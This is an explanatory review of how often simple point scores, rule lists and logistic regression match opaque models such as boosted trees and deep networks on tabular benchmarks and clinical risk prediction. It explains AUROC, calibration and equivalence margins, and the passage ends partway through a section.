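# How often simple rules match large models on consequential prediction tasks

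## What counts as a simple rule, a large model and a match?

A risk prediction model uses facts about a person to estimate the probability of an event, such as a patient dying within 30 days, a borrower defaulting, or the police rearresting a released defendant. Hospitals, lenders and courts use these models when they decide who gets a bed, a loan or bail. Some models fit on a card and can be worked out by hand in a minute, while others have millions of adjustable numbers and need a computer. To compare the two kinds, researchers usually fit both to the same past records and then test them on cases they held back. The simpler model in the comparison is called the *baseline*.

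In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with the judgement of trained clinicians. The formulas nearly always did as well or better, as he reported in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. His result does not show whether a complicated formula would have beaten the simple ones.

### The range of models

Most of these records are *tabular data*, with one row per person and columns, such as age or number of missed payments, that mean something on their own. The main types of model for such data can be ordered roughly from small to large.

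| Model | How it reaches a prediction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | Adds a few whole-number points; a lookup table converts the total into a risk | Simple rule |
| Rule list | Tries if-then rules in order; the first one that fits gives the prediction | Simple rule if short |
| Decision tree | Follows yes-or-no questions down to an end point (a leaf) that holds the prediction | Simple rule if small |
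| Logistic regression | Multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up, and converts the sum into a probability | Transparent; a simple rule only with few terms |
| Additive model | Reads one value off a curve for each variable, sometimes also for a few pairs, and adds them | Transparent |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Adds the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left | Opaque |
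| Deep network | Passes the variables through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps | Opaque |
| Tabular foundation model | Takes a whole table of past cases plus the new case as input and returns a risk in one pass | Opaque |
| Large language model | Takes the record as text and gives a probability, or turns the record into numbers for another model | Opaque |

A *simple rule* is a model that a person can apply by hand. A *transparent* model has a calculation that a person can read and check in full, even if it is too long to do by hand. An *opaque* model has a calculation too complex to follow.

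Point scores have a long history in lending and medicine. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites APACHE III, a score for the risk of death in intensive care. The practical appeal of point scores is that users need only "add, subtract, and multiply a few numbers" (*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, 2013).

Take an invented score for the risk that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. It gives 3 points for two or more hospital stays in the past year, 2 for age 75 or over, 2 for heart failure, 1 for arrival through the emergency department and 1 for living alone. A man of 81 with heart failure arrived through the emergency department, has had no other stay this year and lives with his wife. He gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points out of a possible 9. The card lists a risk of 3% for 0 points,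 18% for 5 and 52% for 9. Behind the card stands a formula,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3.5 − 0.4 × points)),

which is a logistic regression whose weights are all multiples of 0.4. The whole numbers and the lookup table spare the nurse the exponential.

Such a model can be hard to make even though it is simple to use. Finding the best small tree is a hard computational problem, and older software instead picks one split at a time and never revisits earlier ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches on a classic test problem called Monk 2. A 1984 algorithm that picks one split at a time produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69% of new cases correctly. A newer algorithm that searches for the best balance of size and accuracy found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73% correctly. A poor result for "a decision tree" may therefore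 be due to the fitting method.

Logistic regression can appear on either side of a comparison. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a statistical version, in which the analyst chooses the variables beforehand using subject knowledge, from a machine-learning version, in which software may select the variables and tune the settings for accuracy. Both versions produce a formula of the same form.

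Tabular foundation models are the newest type of large model for tables. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, describes them as large networks that are pretrained on millions of simulated tables and can then predict on a new table without fitting any parameters to it. TabPFN, now at version 3.5, was the first to be widely used.

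### Few variables, readable calculation, public formula

People often conflate three properties when they call a model "simple": using few variables (being *sparse*), having a readable calculation, and having been published by its owner. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built a model for blood clots in the leg that uses six variables and 1,000 trees. It is sparse, but nobody could follow it. A logistic regression on 69 variables is transparent, because all its weights fit on a page or two and an auditor can check every one, but it is not a simple rule, because no clinician would work through it at the bedside.

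Secrecy is separate from complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. Calling the first kind *opaque* and the second *proprietary* is clearer. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance of rearrest, is proprietary, but Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. Publishing a proprietary model with a simple formula would be enough to make it transparent. TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model that Ebrahim describes as open, is still opaque because its arithmetic is too complicated for anyone to follow.

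The border between a simple rule and a merely transparent model is a matter of judgement. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between models that a person can understand as a whole and calculate, such as small trees, and models whose parts a person can read one at a time, such as additive models. They capped ordinary trees at six levels of questions, which allows up to 64 leaves, though any one case passes through at most six questions. Rudin and colleagues cite the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

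### Ranking: the AUROC

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Every person who had the outcome is paired with every person who did not. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had the outcome, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains. A tie counts as half.

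Suppose two patients had the outcome, with predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three did not, with predicted risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who had the outcome with each who did not gives six pairs. The 40% patient ranks above all three patients without the outcome. The 15% patient ranks above two of them and below the one at 30%. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

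The AUROC depends on the sample as well as the model. Adding two obviously healthy patients with predicted risks of 1% brings the total to ten pairs, nine of them in the correct order. This raises the AUROC to 0.90 without any change to the model. Rudin and colleagues mention an example from fertility medicine in which a sample full of obvious cases had inflated the reported AUROC. Two AUROCs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same cases.

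### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event.

A model can rank patients correctly and still estimate their risks badly. If 100 patients have a true risk of 10% and another 100 have a true risk of 40%, a model that doubles every risk predicts 20% and 80%. It still ranks every high-risk patient above every low-risk one, so its AUROC is 0.70, the same as using the true risks. No model could do better with only this information, so 0.70 is the *noise ceiling* of the example. But the model predicts 100 events when about 50 will occur, and if doctors treat everyone above 15%, they will treat all 200 patients instead of only the 100 at high risk.

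Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and a version of the Framingham score had 0.776, so the Framingham version ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

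Bad calibration is often easier to repair than bad ranking, since an analyst with enough local data can rescale the risks. In tests on real patient data, Ebrahim found that 500 local patients were enough to restore most of the calibration lost when a model was applied to a population with a different event rate. But in his simulations of models built on 500 patients, rescaling with only 100 local patients made calibration worse.

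### Four meanings of "match"

When a study reports that a simple model matched a complex one, it may mean any of four things.

The most common and weakest criterion for a match is that the difference was not statistically significant. A significance test assumes there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would then be, so it can provide evidence against that assumption but never for it. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that about half of research papers present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. This mistake is serious when there are few cases. *Which score best predicts new-onset AF after primary PCI in STEMI?*, a comparison of four scores for a heart-rhythm disorder, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC gap of 0.05 required at least 72 patients with the event, or 900 patients at the expected event rate of 8%. The number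 needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 25 times as many events, or about 1,800. A study with 40 events will often find "no significant difference" between a good model and a clearly worse one.

A better claim is that the gap lies within a margin fixed in advance. Halsey describes the test for this, which amounts to checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin. For example, suppose two invented studies both find no significant difference. The interval for the AUROC gap runs from −0.004 to 0.008 in the first study and from −0.04 to 0.08 in the second. With a margin of 0.01, the first study shows a match and the second is inconclusive.

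Whether a simple rule counts as a match then depends on the margin, and researchers choose very different ones. *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index*, an emergency-room study, allowed a loss of 0.01 AUROC. *Derivation and validation of a screening tool for stroke-associated sepsis* allowed 0.06, based on clinical experience. A wide margin can hide real differences between models. Ebrahim included an "oracle" that predicted each simulated patient's true risk, and in 12 of 48 main scenarios even this perfect model was rated only equivalent to a logistic regression in calibration error.

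A margin can also declare a match where a significance test would not. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared TabPFN with the best of twelve established models on each of twelve tasks. The confidence intervals never overlapped: TabPFN was ahead on two tasks and behind on ten. The title says "matches" because most gaps were within 0.02. (The winners among the established models were nearly all boosted trees, so the study pits one opaque model against another.)

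A *match* is a gap of at most 0.01 AUROC on the same cases, and *close* means a gap of at most 0.03. These cut-offs are conventions with no theory behind them. A gap of 0.01 means that one more pair in a hundred is ranked in the wrong order. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a study of deaths within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery, includes models that used only facts known before the operation. Among these, a logistic regression scored 0.742 with 16 variables and 0.739 with ten, a gap of 0.003, which is a match. A machine-learning model scored 0.792 with 28 variables and 0.776 with ten, a gap of 0.016, which is close. The gap between the two ten-variable models is 0.037, which is neither a match nor close.

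A third meaning is that both models lead to the same decisions, which equal AUROCs do not guarantee. In the leg-clot study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, a logistic regression and a neural network both scored 0.84 on 6,087 patients, of whom 1,146 had a clot. Doctors in this setting investigate anyone with a risk above 2%. At that threshold, the regression caught 98% of the clots and the network 82%, so the regression missed roughly 20 clots and the network 200. The regression also produced more false alarms, about 3,400 compared with the network's 1,200. Yusufujiang and colleagues judged both models well calibrated, but by their own figures about 5% of the patients whom the network put below 2% had a clot, so its risk estimates were too low in the range that matters for the decision. They also scored the models on the patients used to build them, so results on new patients could differ.

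In the strictest sense, a simpler model matches a large one if people fare no worse when decision-makers use it, with no more deaths, defaults or needless detention. Showing this takes a trial, or at least a careful comparison of outcomes under each model. A common substitute is *net benefit*, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by their relative harm, from correct detections, but studies rarely report even that. In a 2019 review discussed by Hu and colleagues, only one of 71 clinical studies reported any measure of clinical usefulness.

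## How often do simple models match complex ones on general tabular benchmarks?

In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), the computer scientist Robert Holte tested rules that use only one variable. His program, 1R, first divides numeric variables such as age into ranges. For each variable, it then makes a rule that predicts the most common outcome for each value or range, and it keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. On most of his 16 public datasets, this rule was only a few percentage points less accurate than the decision trees of the time.

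The statistician David Hand later made a similar case with somewhat larger models. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI repository, a public collection of test datasets. Predictive power here means improvement over a naive guess. If always guessing the more common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that is wrong 12% of the time achieves 90% of the best model's improvement but makes a fifth more mistakes.

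Rudin and colleagues make the broadest version of the claim, that most machine-learning algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. Testing it requires counting how often simple models match complex ones across many datasets, and these counts vary considerably.

### The 70 percent figure

In one popular count, researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp found that "a more explainable white box model could be used without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* A summary of their magazine article, INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), repeats the figure.

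In the study, the best opaque model beat the best simple one on 62 of 90 datasets, or 69%. A simple model did at least as well on the other 28, or 31%. The popular claim that simple models gave up nothing on 70% of datasets is therefore wrong, since they did worse on about that share. The claim may rest on treating small losses as no loss, because the researchers found that the loss was small on most datasets and very large on a few, but it includes no margin.

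The 31% is still interesting because the study defined "white box" strictly. It counted only decision trees with at most seven leaves, lists of at most seven if-then rules, and logistic regressions with at most seven weights, all of which are simple rules. The opaque models were random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which draw curved boundaries between the outcomes), and trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements. A large logistic regression is still transparent, so some of the "opaque" wins may have come from readable models.

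The researchers trained each model on three quarters of a dataset and tested it on the rest. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that have the outcome with the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags. They then compared the best model on each side, chosen by its test score. This favours the opaque side, which had more models, because each extra model is another chance of a lucky score. But the opaque side had no gradient-boosted trees, which are usually the strongest opaque models for tables, and this put it at a disadvantage. It is hard to say which flaw has the larger effect.

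The researchers also trained small models on the opaque model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. Where the opaque model was ahead, these copies did better on average than small models trained on the real outcomes. One possible reason is that the opaque model's predictions are less noisy. The copies were also selected from five kinds of model instead of three, so some of the gain may again be luck.

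### Additive models

There is better evidence that larger transparent models match complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, searching widely over settings for a total of 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability on tabular data.

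That conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which a more readable model always predicts worse, and a few counterexamples are enough to do that. Additive models could still have lost on many of the 20 datasets. The result is also not evidence about simple rules, because an additive model with 30 curves is not a simple rule.

Billa and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 16 methods on 216 datasets. It shows how transparent models rank against each other, but not how often they match opaque ones, because it included no opaque models. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) came first, and plain linear models and decision trees did much worse.

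On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, such as default or rearrest, the ranking mostly disappeared. EBMs kept a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the variables as unrelated to one another, did badly. Logistic regression, small trees and the rest overlapped. The best and worst models on a typical dataset still differed noticeably, but different models won on different datasets. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the winner from a dataset's features, such as its size and how balanced the outcomes were, and mostly failed, so finding the best transparent model for a yes-or-no outcome requires trying several.

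### Which datasets get counted

Suppose a logistic regression ties with boosted trees on 60 of 100 datasets. If a benchmark's designers exclude those 60, the two models tie on none of the remaining 40.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) dropped a dataset as "too easy" if a logistic or linear regression with default settings scored within 5% of both a default neural network and default boosted trees. For example, they would drop a dataset if the regression classified 78% of cases correctly and the other two 80% and 81%. They reasoned that a tie suggests all the models are already close to the best score that noise in the data allows, so the dataset cannot help compare trees with neural networks. This is sensible for their question, but it means the 45 datasets they kept cannot show how often a regression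 is good enough.

They also discarded cases until both outcomes were equally common, whereas most risk prediction concerns a minority outcome. They then rescaled each dataset's scores so that the best model got 1 and a weak one got 0, so a one-percentage-point difference on one dataset can look as large as a twenty-point difference on another.

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023), McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 algorithms on a large and varied collection of datasets, then released the 36 hardest as a benchmark. Because they filtered the datasets after their experiments instead of before, researchers who use only those 36 will see fewer ties than McElfresh and colleagues did.

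Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) probably made the most careful selection of datasets, in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They rejected, among others, duplicates, tables made from images, datasets with no real prediction task and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. They did not reject datasets for being easy. Only 12 of the 47 datasets in Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark met their criteria, and only 13 of the 196 in McElfresh and colleagues' benchmark did. Earlier counts therefore rely largely on datasets that a strict reviewer would not accept as tests of real prediction.

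*Position* (2026) lists 30 of the 51 datasets as having a yes-or-no outcome, 8 as having more than two categories and 13 as having a numerical outcome. They include loan defaults and hospital readmissions, but also wine ratings and the prices of used Fiat 500s.

Simple models do poorly on this benchmark. Erickson and colleagues rank models with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a dataset counts as a game and the more accurate model wins. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is

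1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the first version of the leaderboard, from June 2025, LightGBM (a widely used program for boosted trees) reached 1532 after tuning and averaging over several settings. The EBM reached 1292 with the same treatment. The gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should win on about 80% of datasets. An untuned random forest has 1000 by definition, and no version of linear or logistic regression got as high as 970. Against a model rated below 970, LightGBM should win more than 96% of the time. (Tabular foundation models did best on the smaller datasets.)

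However, an Elo rating depends only on who wins, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. Erickson and colleagues also report that the best model's error on each dataset was, on average, 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUROC. If these averages held on a task where the best model has an AUROC of 0.87, LightGBM would have about 0.858 and the EBM about 0.848. So a transparent model could lose four times out of five and still be only about 0.01 behind LightGBM, which is a borderline match. This conversion is rough because the averages also cover datasets without a yes-or-no outcome.

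Tuning also affects this comparison. With default settings, the EBM (1202) nearly matched LightGBM (1206), but both were far behind CatBoost (1432), another program for boosted trees.

### A near-tie and a collapse

Averages like these hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tests a new kind of neural network on seven datasets and also reports scores for the standard models. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. XGBoost is another program for boosted trees.

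| Dataset | Rows | Possible outcomes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 1,000 | 2 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income above a threshold | 48,842 | 2 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 2 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Hand gestures | 9,873 | 5 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
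| Forest cover | 581,012 | 7 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 4 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

On the German loans, logistic regression scores 0.015 below XGBoost but above both the random forest (0.657) and the ordinary neural network (0.693). On the car ratings, it scores 0.616 below XGBoost. Always predicting the most common rating would score about 0.21, so the regression learned very little.

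The car dataset is synthetic. It lists once every possible combination of six variables, such as price, number of seats and safety (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728), and a fixed set of rules assigned the ratings. The ratings contain no noise, so a model that recovers the rules can score perfectly. One rule is that a car with low safety is unacceptable at any price. A logistic regression adds up points for each variable, so a low price can always offset part of the penalty for low safety. A decision tree can split on safety first and classify every low-safety car as unacceptable without using the other variables. The tree in the table scores 0.932.

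With loans, by contrast, whether someone repays depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that are in none of the columns. Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart. The warning signs that are in the columns seem to add up fairly well, each raising the risk somewhat, and a logistic regression can represent that pattern. Similarly, in the INSEAD and Antwerp study, opaque models had a larger advantage where a straight boundary separated the outcomes poorly, and a smaller one where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome.

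Grinsztajn et al. and Erickson et al. both exclude datasets like the car ratings, where a fixed rule determines the outcome from the columns. Benchmarks that include such datasets make simple models look worse than they would on records of real people. The three datasets in the table where performance collapses are also the three with more than two outcomes. On the four yes-or-no datasets, logistic regression trails XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.149.

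The decision tree almost closes the largest of those four gaps, in predicting which customers will leave a bank, so a more flexible readable model might have been enough. F1 also depends on yes-or-no labels, so a regression whose predicted risks seldom pass 50% gets a low score even if it ranks customers well. Elhadri and colleagues tuned only the number of fitting steps for logistic regression, but several settings for XGBoost.

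### Rules short enough to apply by hand

The decision trees in that table could be up to 20 questions deep, which can mean thousands of leaves, so they are transparent but far from simple. The same is true of the network that Elhadri and colleagues propose. They call it fully interpretable because each internal feature comes with a short rule, but an average prediction on the German loans involves 19 of these features, with about three conditions each. Their method also sometimes fails to find a rule for a feature.

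Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, provide a better test, because they report the length of each model next to its AUROC. Their method learns a set of if-then rules, gives each rule a weight, adds up the weights of the rules that apply, and converts the sum into a probability. This is a point score in which some of the points depend on combinations of facts. They measure length by the total number of conditions in all the rules, and cite experiments with human readers suggesting that people can no longer understand a rule set with more than 50. The opaque competitor is TabM, a deep network that is among the strongest models on TabArena. (All three authors are affiliated with a company that sells products based on TT-Sparse.)

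| Prediction task | Rows | TT-Sparse AUROC | Conditions | TabM AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 1,000 | 0.792 | 54 | 0.733 | +0.059 |
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.755 | 15 | 0.719 | +0.036 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 | +0.025 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 | +0.007 |
| Credit card default | 13,272 | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 | +0.003 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 4,966 | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 | −0.001 |
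| Income | 48,842 | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 | −0.008 |
| Bank marketing | 45,210 | 0.910 | 112 | 0.935 | −0.025 |
| House prices | 20,640 | 0.931 | 62 | 0.967 | −0.036 |
| Eye movements | 7,608 | 0.631 | 76 | 0.680 | −0.049 |
| Electricity prices | 38,474 | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 | −0.084 |
| Jungle chess positions | 44,819 | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 | −0.105 |
| Road accidents | 111,762 | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 | −0.109 |
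| Forest cover | 423,680 | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 | −0.125 |

The rules matched or beat the network on seven of the 14 datasets and came close on one more. But three of those seven rule sets have more than 50 conditions. Counting only rule sets short enough to understand leaves four of the 14 datasets: blood donation, diabetes, heart disease and rearrest. That is 29%, close to the 31% from the INSEAD and Antwerp study, but with so few datasets the similarity may be a coincidence.

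The seven successes all concern what people do or what happens to them: repaying, giving blood, falling ill, earning, being rearrested. Most of the clear failures concern other subjects, such as electricity prices, forests and a board game. This pattern is encouraging for the use of simple rules in medicine, credit and justice, but dataset size could explain part of it. The four smallest datasets are all among the successes, and a deep network usually needs many cases to show an advantage. Size can't fully explain the pattern, because the rules also matched the network on income, with almost 49,000 rows. The leads on the smallest datasets are also uncertain, because Soegeng and colleagues tested on a fifth of each dataset, which for blood donation is about 150 people.

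Small trees did much worse in the same experiments. GOSDT, which finds the tree with the provably best balance of accuracy and size, produced some of the shortest models, but its AUROC ranked near the bottom of the nine rule-based methods. On the COMPAS data, GOSDT scored 0.677 with 13 conditions, while TT-Sparse scored 0.730 with nine. On bank marketing, GOSDT scored 0.666 and TT-Sparse scored 0.910.

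These results are hard to reconcile with those of Billa and colleagues, who found GOSDT about as accurate as ordinary decision trees, with far fewer branches. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. Billa and colleagues used F1, which needs only a yes or no for each case. The GOSDT tree that Soegeng and colleagues print as an example gives a yes or no at each leaf instead of a risk. If they computed the AUROC from such predictions, all cases with the same prediction are tied, and the AUROC is the average of the share of events and the share of non-events that the tree classifies correctly. Only 12% of the customers in the bank data said yes, so a tree built to be right as often as possible will predict no for nearly everyone. It will then miss most of the events and have a low AUROC, even if its leaves separate likely from unlikely customers quite well. Replacing each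 leaf's yes or no with the share of past cases there that had the outcome would give a fairer test, and the tree would be no harder to use.

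## How often do simple models match complex ones in clinical prediction?

Clinical researchers often fit a logistic regression and several machine-learning models to the same patients, so medicine offers many direct comparisons. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 such studies from 2016 and 2017, all of which used structured records rather than images or signals. Fifty-eight of the studies reported usable AUROCs, which gave 282 comparisons between a logistic regression and a machine-learning model.

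### Fair and unfair comparisons

Christodoulou and colleagues checked each pair for five problems:

- The researchers tested a model on data that had helped to build it, or did not explain how they tested it.
- They let the data narrow down the variables for one model but not the other.
- They handled continuous variables, such as age, differently for the two models.
- They offered the two models different variables.
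- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one model.

A pair counted as low risk of bias only if it clearly had none of these problems. By this standard, 145 pairs were at low risk and 137 at high risk.

Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, Christodoulou and colleagues measured the gaps on a log scale, log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). The average gap was 0.00 in the pairs at low risk of bias. In the pairs at high risk of bias, where the comparison may have been unfair, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.75 for regression.

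The most common problem was how researchers tested the models. Some tuned settings or chose variables using data from all the patients, including those they later used for testing. This error tends to help flexible models more, because they can fit more of the chance patterns in the data.

The review's title slightly overstates its result. The 95% confidence interval for the low-risk pairs runs from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. If a regression scores 0.75, the average machine-learning model would score between 0.715 and 0.782. A large average advantage for machine learning is therefore unlikely, but an advantage of 0.03 is possible.

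The average also includes some weak machine-learning methods. The most common, used in 30 studies, was a single decision tree, and trees did worse than all the other methods. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used only one hidden layer. The datasets were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight events per variable. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per variable as a regression. Many of the 71 studies may have had too little data for a flexible model to show an advantage.

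Finally, the result concerns ranking only. Fifty-six of the 71 studies did not address calibration at all.

### Later reviews

A newer review seems to contradict this one. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of deaths after abdominal surgery, with 372,343 patients. Machine learning had a higher AUROC than logistic regression, by 0.058 for deaths within 30 days and 0.051 for deaths within 90 days. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, though their lower bounds are about 0.01.

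However, Escandón-Villalobos and colleagues rated none of the 11 studies as low risk of bias. They rated five as high risk and six as unclear, mostly because the researchers had not tested their models on outside patients or had not explained how they built them. The pooled lead is almost the same as in the high-risk half of the 2019 review, where it was about 0.06 for a regression at 0.75. The new review therefore replicates the older finding about doubtful comparisons but provides no evidence about sound ones.

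Reviews that average over separate studies are harder to interpret because the studies used different patients. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review, covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after a surgeon reopens the blocked artery. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for the regressions and 0.81 for the machine-learning models. The machine-learning scores varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for the regressions. The reviewers suspect this is due to small samples and overfitting, which can produce both very low scores and unrealistically high ones.

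### A small study done carefully

Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, avoided most of these problems. They compared models for telling type 1 from type 2 diabetes in adults diagnosed by age 50. Mistakes are dangerous because people with type 1 need insulin to survive. They gave a logistic regression and six machine-learning algorithms the same seven variables, including age at diagnosis, body mass index and a blood test for antibodies. They tuned every algorithm on 960 patients from Exeter and tested it on 504 patients from a separate study around Oxford.

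The regression scored 0.95 and the six algorithms scored between 0.92 and 0.94. With only 105 cases of type 1 in the test group, these differences may be due to chance. The regression and the neural network gave each patient nearly the same risk, with a correlation of 0.992, even though the network could have learned a more complicated pattern.

Lynam and colleagues also found that boosted trees and the neural network had the best calibration, while the regression's was satisfactory and the random forest's was poor. The regression's net benefit equalled or exceeded that of the other models over a wide range of thresholds and was lower only at high ones. Doctors would rarely use a high threshold here, since withholding insulin from someone with type 1 is much worse than giving it to someone with type 2.

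### Millions of surgical patients

*Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a benchmark that tests whether more data lets complex models outperform simple ones. The researchers trained several kinds of model on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. They left out 2023 because the period for recording outcomes ran across the turn of the year. Every model used the same 69 variables, all known before the operation and reviewed by clinicians, to predict four outcomes within 30 days.

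The FT-Transformer, a deep network that adapts the design behind large language models to tables, had the best AUROCs, from 0.755 to 0.955 depending on the outcome. Logistic regression's AUROCs were 0.010 to 0.030 lower. A simpler neural network was statistically indistinguishable from the FT-Transformer. The researchers also used a large language model to turn each record into numbers for a classifier, which had a lower range of AUROCs, from 0.736 to 0.945.

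The transformer was slightly better than the regression, and with almost a million test cases, gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance, although Yesil's title says that simple models "match" complex ones. By the cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.03, the regression was close on all four outcomes and at best a borderline match. With five million training cases, the complex models had about as good a chance as they will ever get with these variables, so small samples can't be the main reason that regression does well.

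Simple and complex models also perform similarly in heart surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 227,087 operations in the British national registry. Boosted trees and other models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk formula based on logistic regression. The new models had an advantage because they were trained on patients from the same registry, while EuroSCORE II was developed elsewhere and used without retraining.

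### When a lead shrinks on later patients

The hip-fracture study, *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, shows how much the gap between models can depend on the data used to test them. The ten-variable models described earlier were 0.037 apart on the 2011–2017 records used to develop them. The researchers then applied the models, unchanged, to 47,276 patients who had surgery between 2018 and 2020.

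| Information used | Version | Logistic regression | Machine learning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Short | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.003 |
| Before surgery | Full | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.016 |
| Before, during and after surgery | Short | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.021 |
| Before, during and after surgery | Full | 0.829 | 0.865 | 0.036 |

The gap between the ten-variable models fell from 0.037 on the earlier patients to 0.003 on the later ones, because the regression did slightly better and the machine-learning model did worse. The machine-learning model's earlier score had a wide confidence interval, from 0.73 to 0.82, so part of its lead was probably luck.

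Machine learning remained clearly better only in the full model, which includes events during and after the operation. Some of these events, such as a pulmonary embolism or a second operation, can happen shortly before the death the model is supposed to predict. A surgeon could not use this model at the end of the operation because some of its inputs would not exist yet.

The ten-variable regression ranked the later patients well but overestimated their risk. According to its calibration figures, patients with a predicted risk of 7% had an actual risk of about 5%. The regression also requires data on recent weight loss of more than 10%, which the registry stopped recording after 2020. For their online calculator, the researchers chose a 15-variable machine-learning model that does not need the discontinued variables.

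### Three variables and a better curve

In *Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients*, Osawa, Goto and colleagues (2020) used health checks and insurance claims for 36,316 working-age people in Japan to predict who would be among the most expensive 5% of patients the following year. With 25 variables, logistic regression scored 0.824, boosted trees 0.844 and a deep network 0.842.

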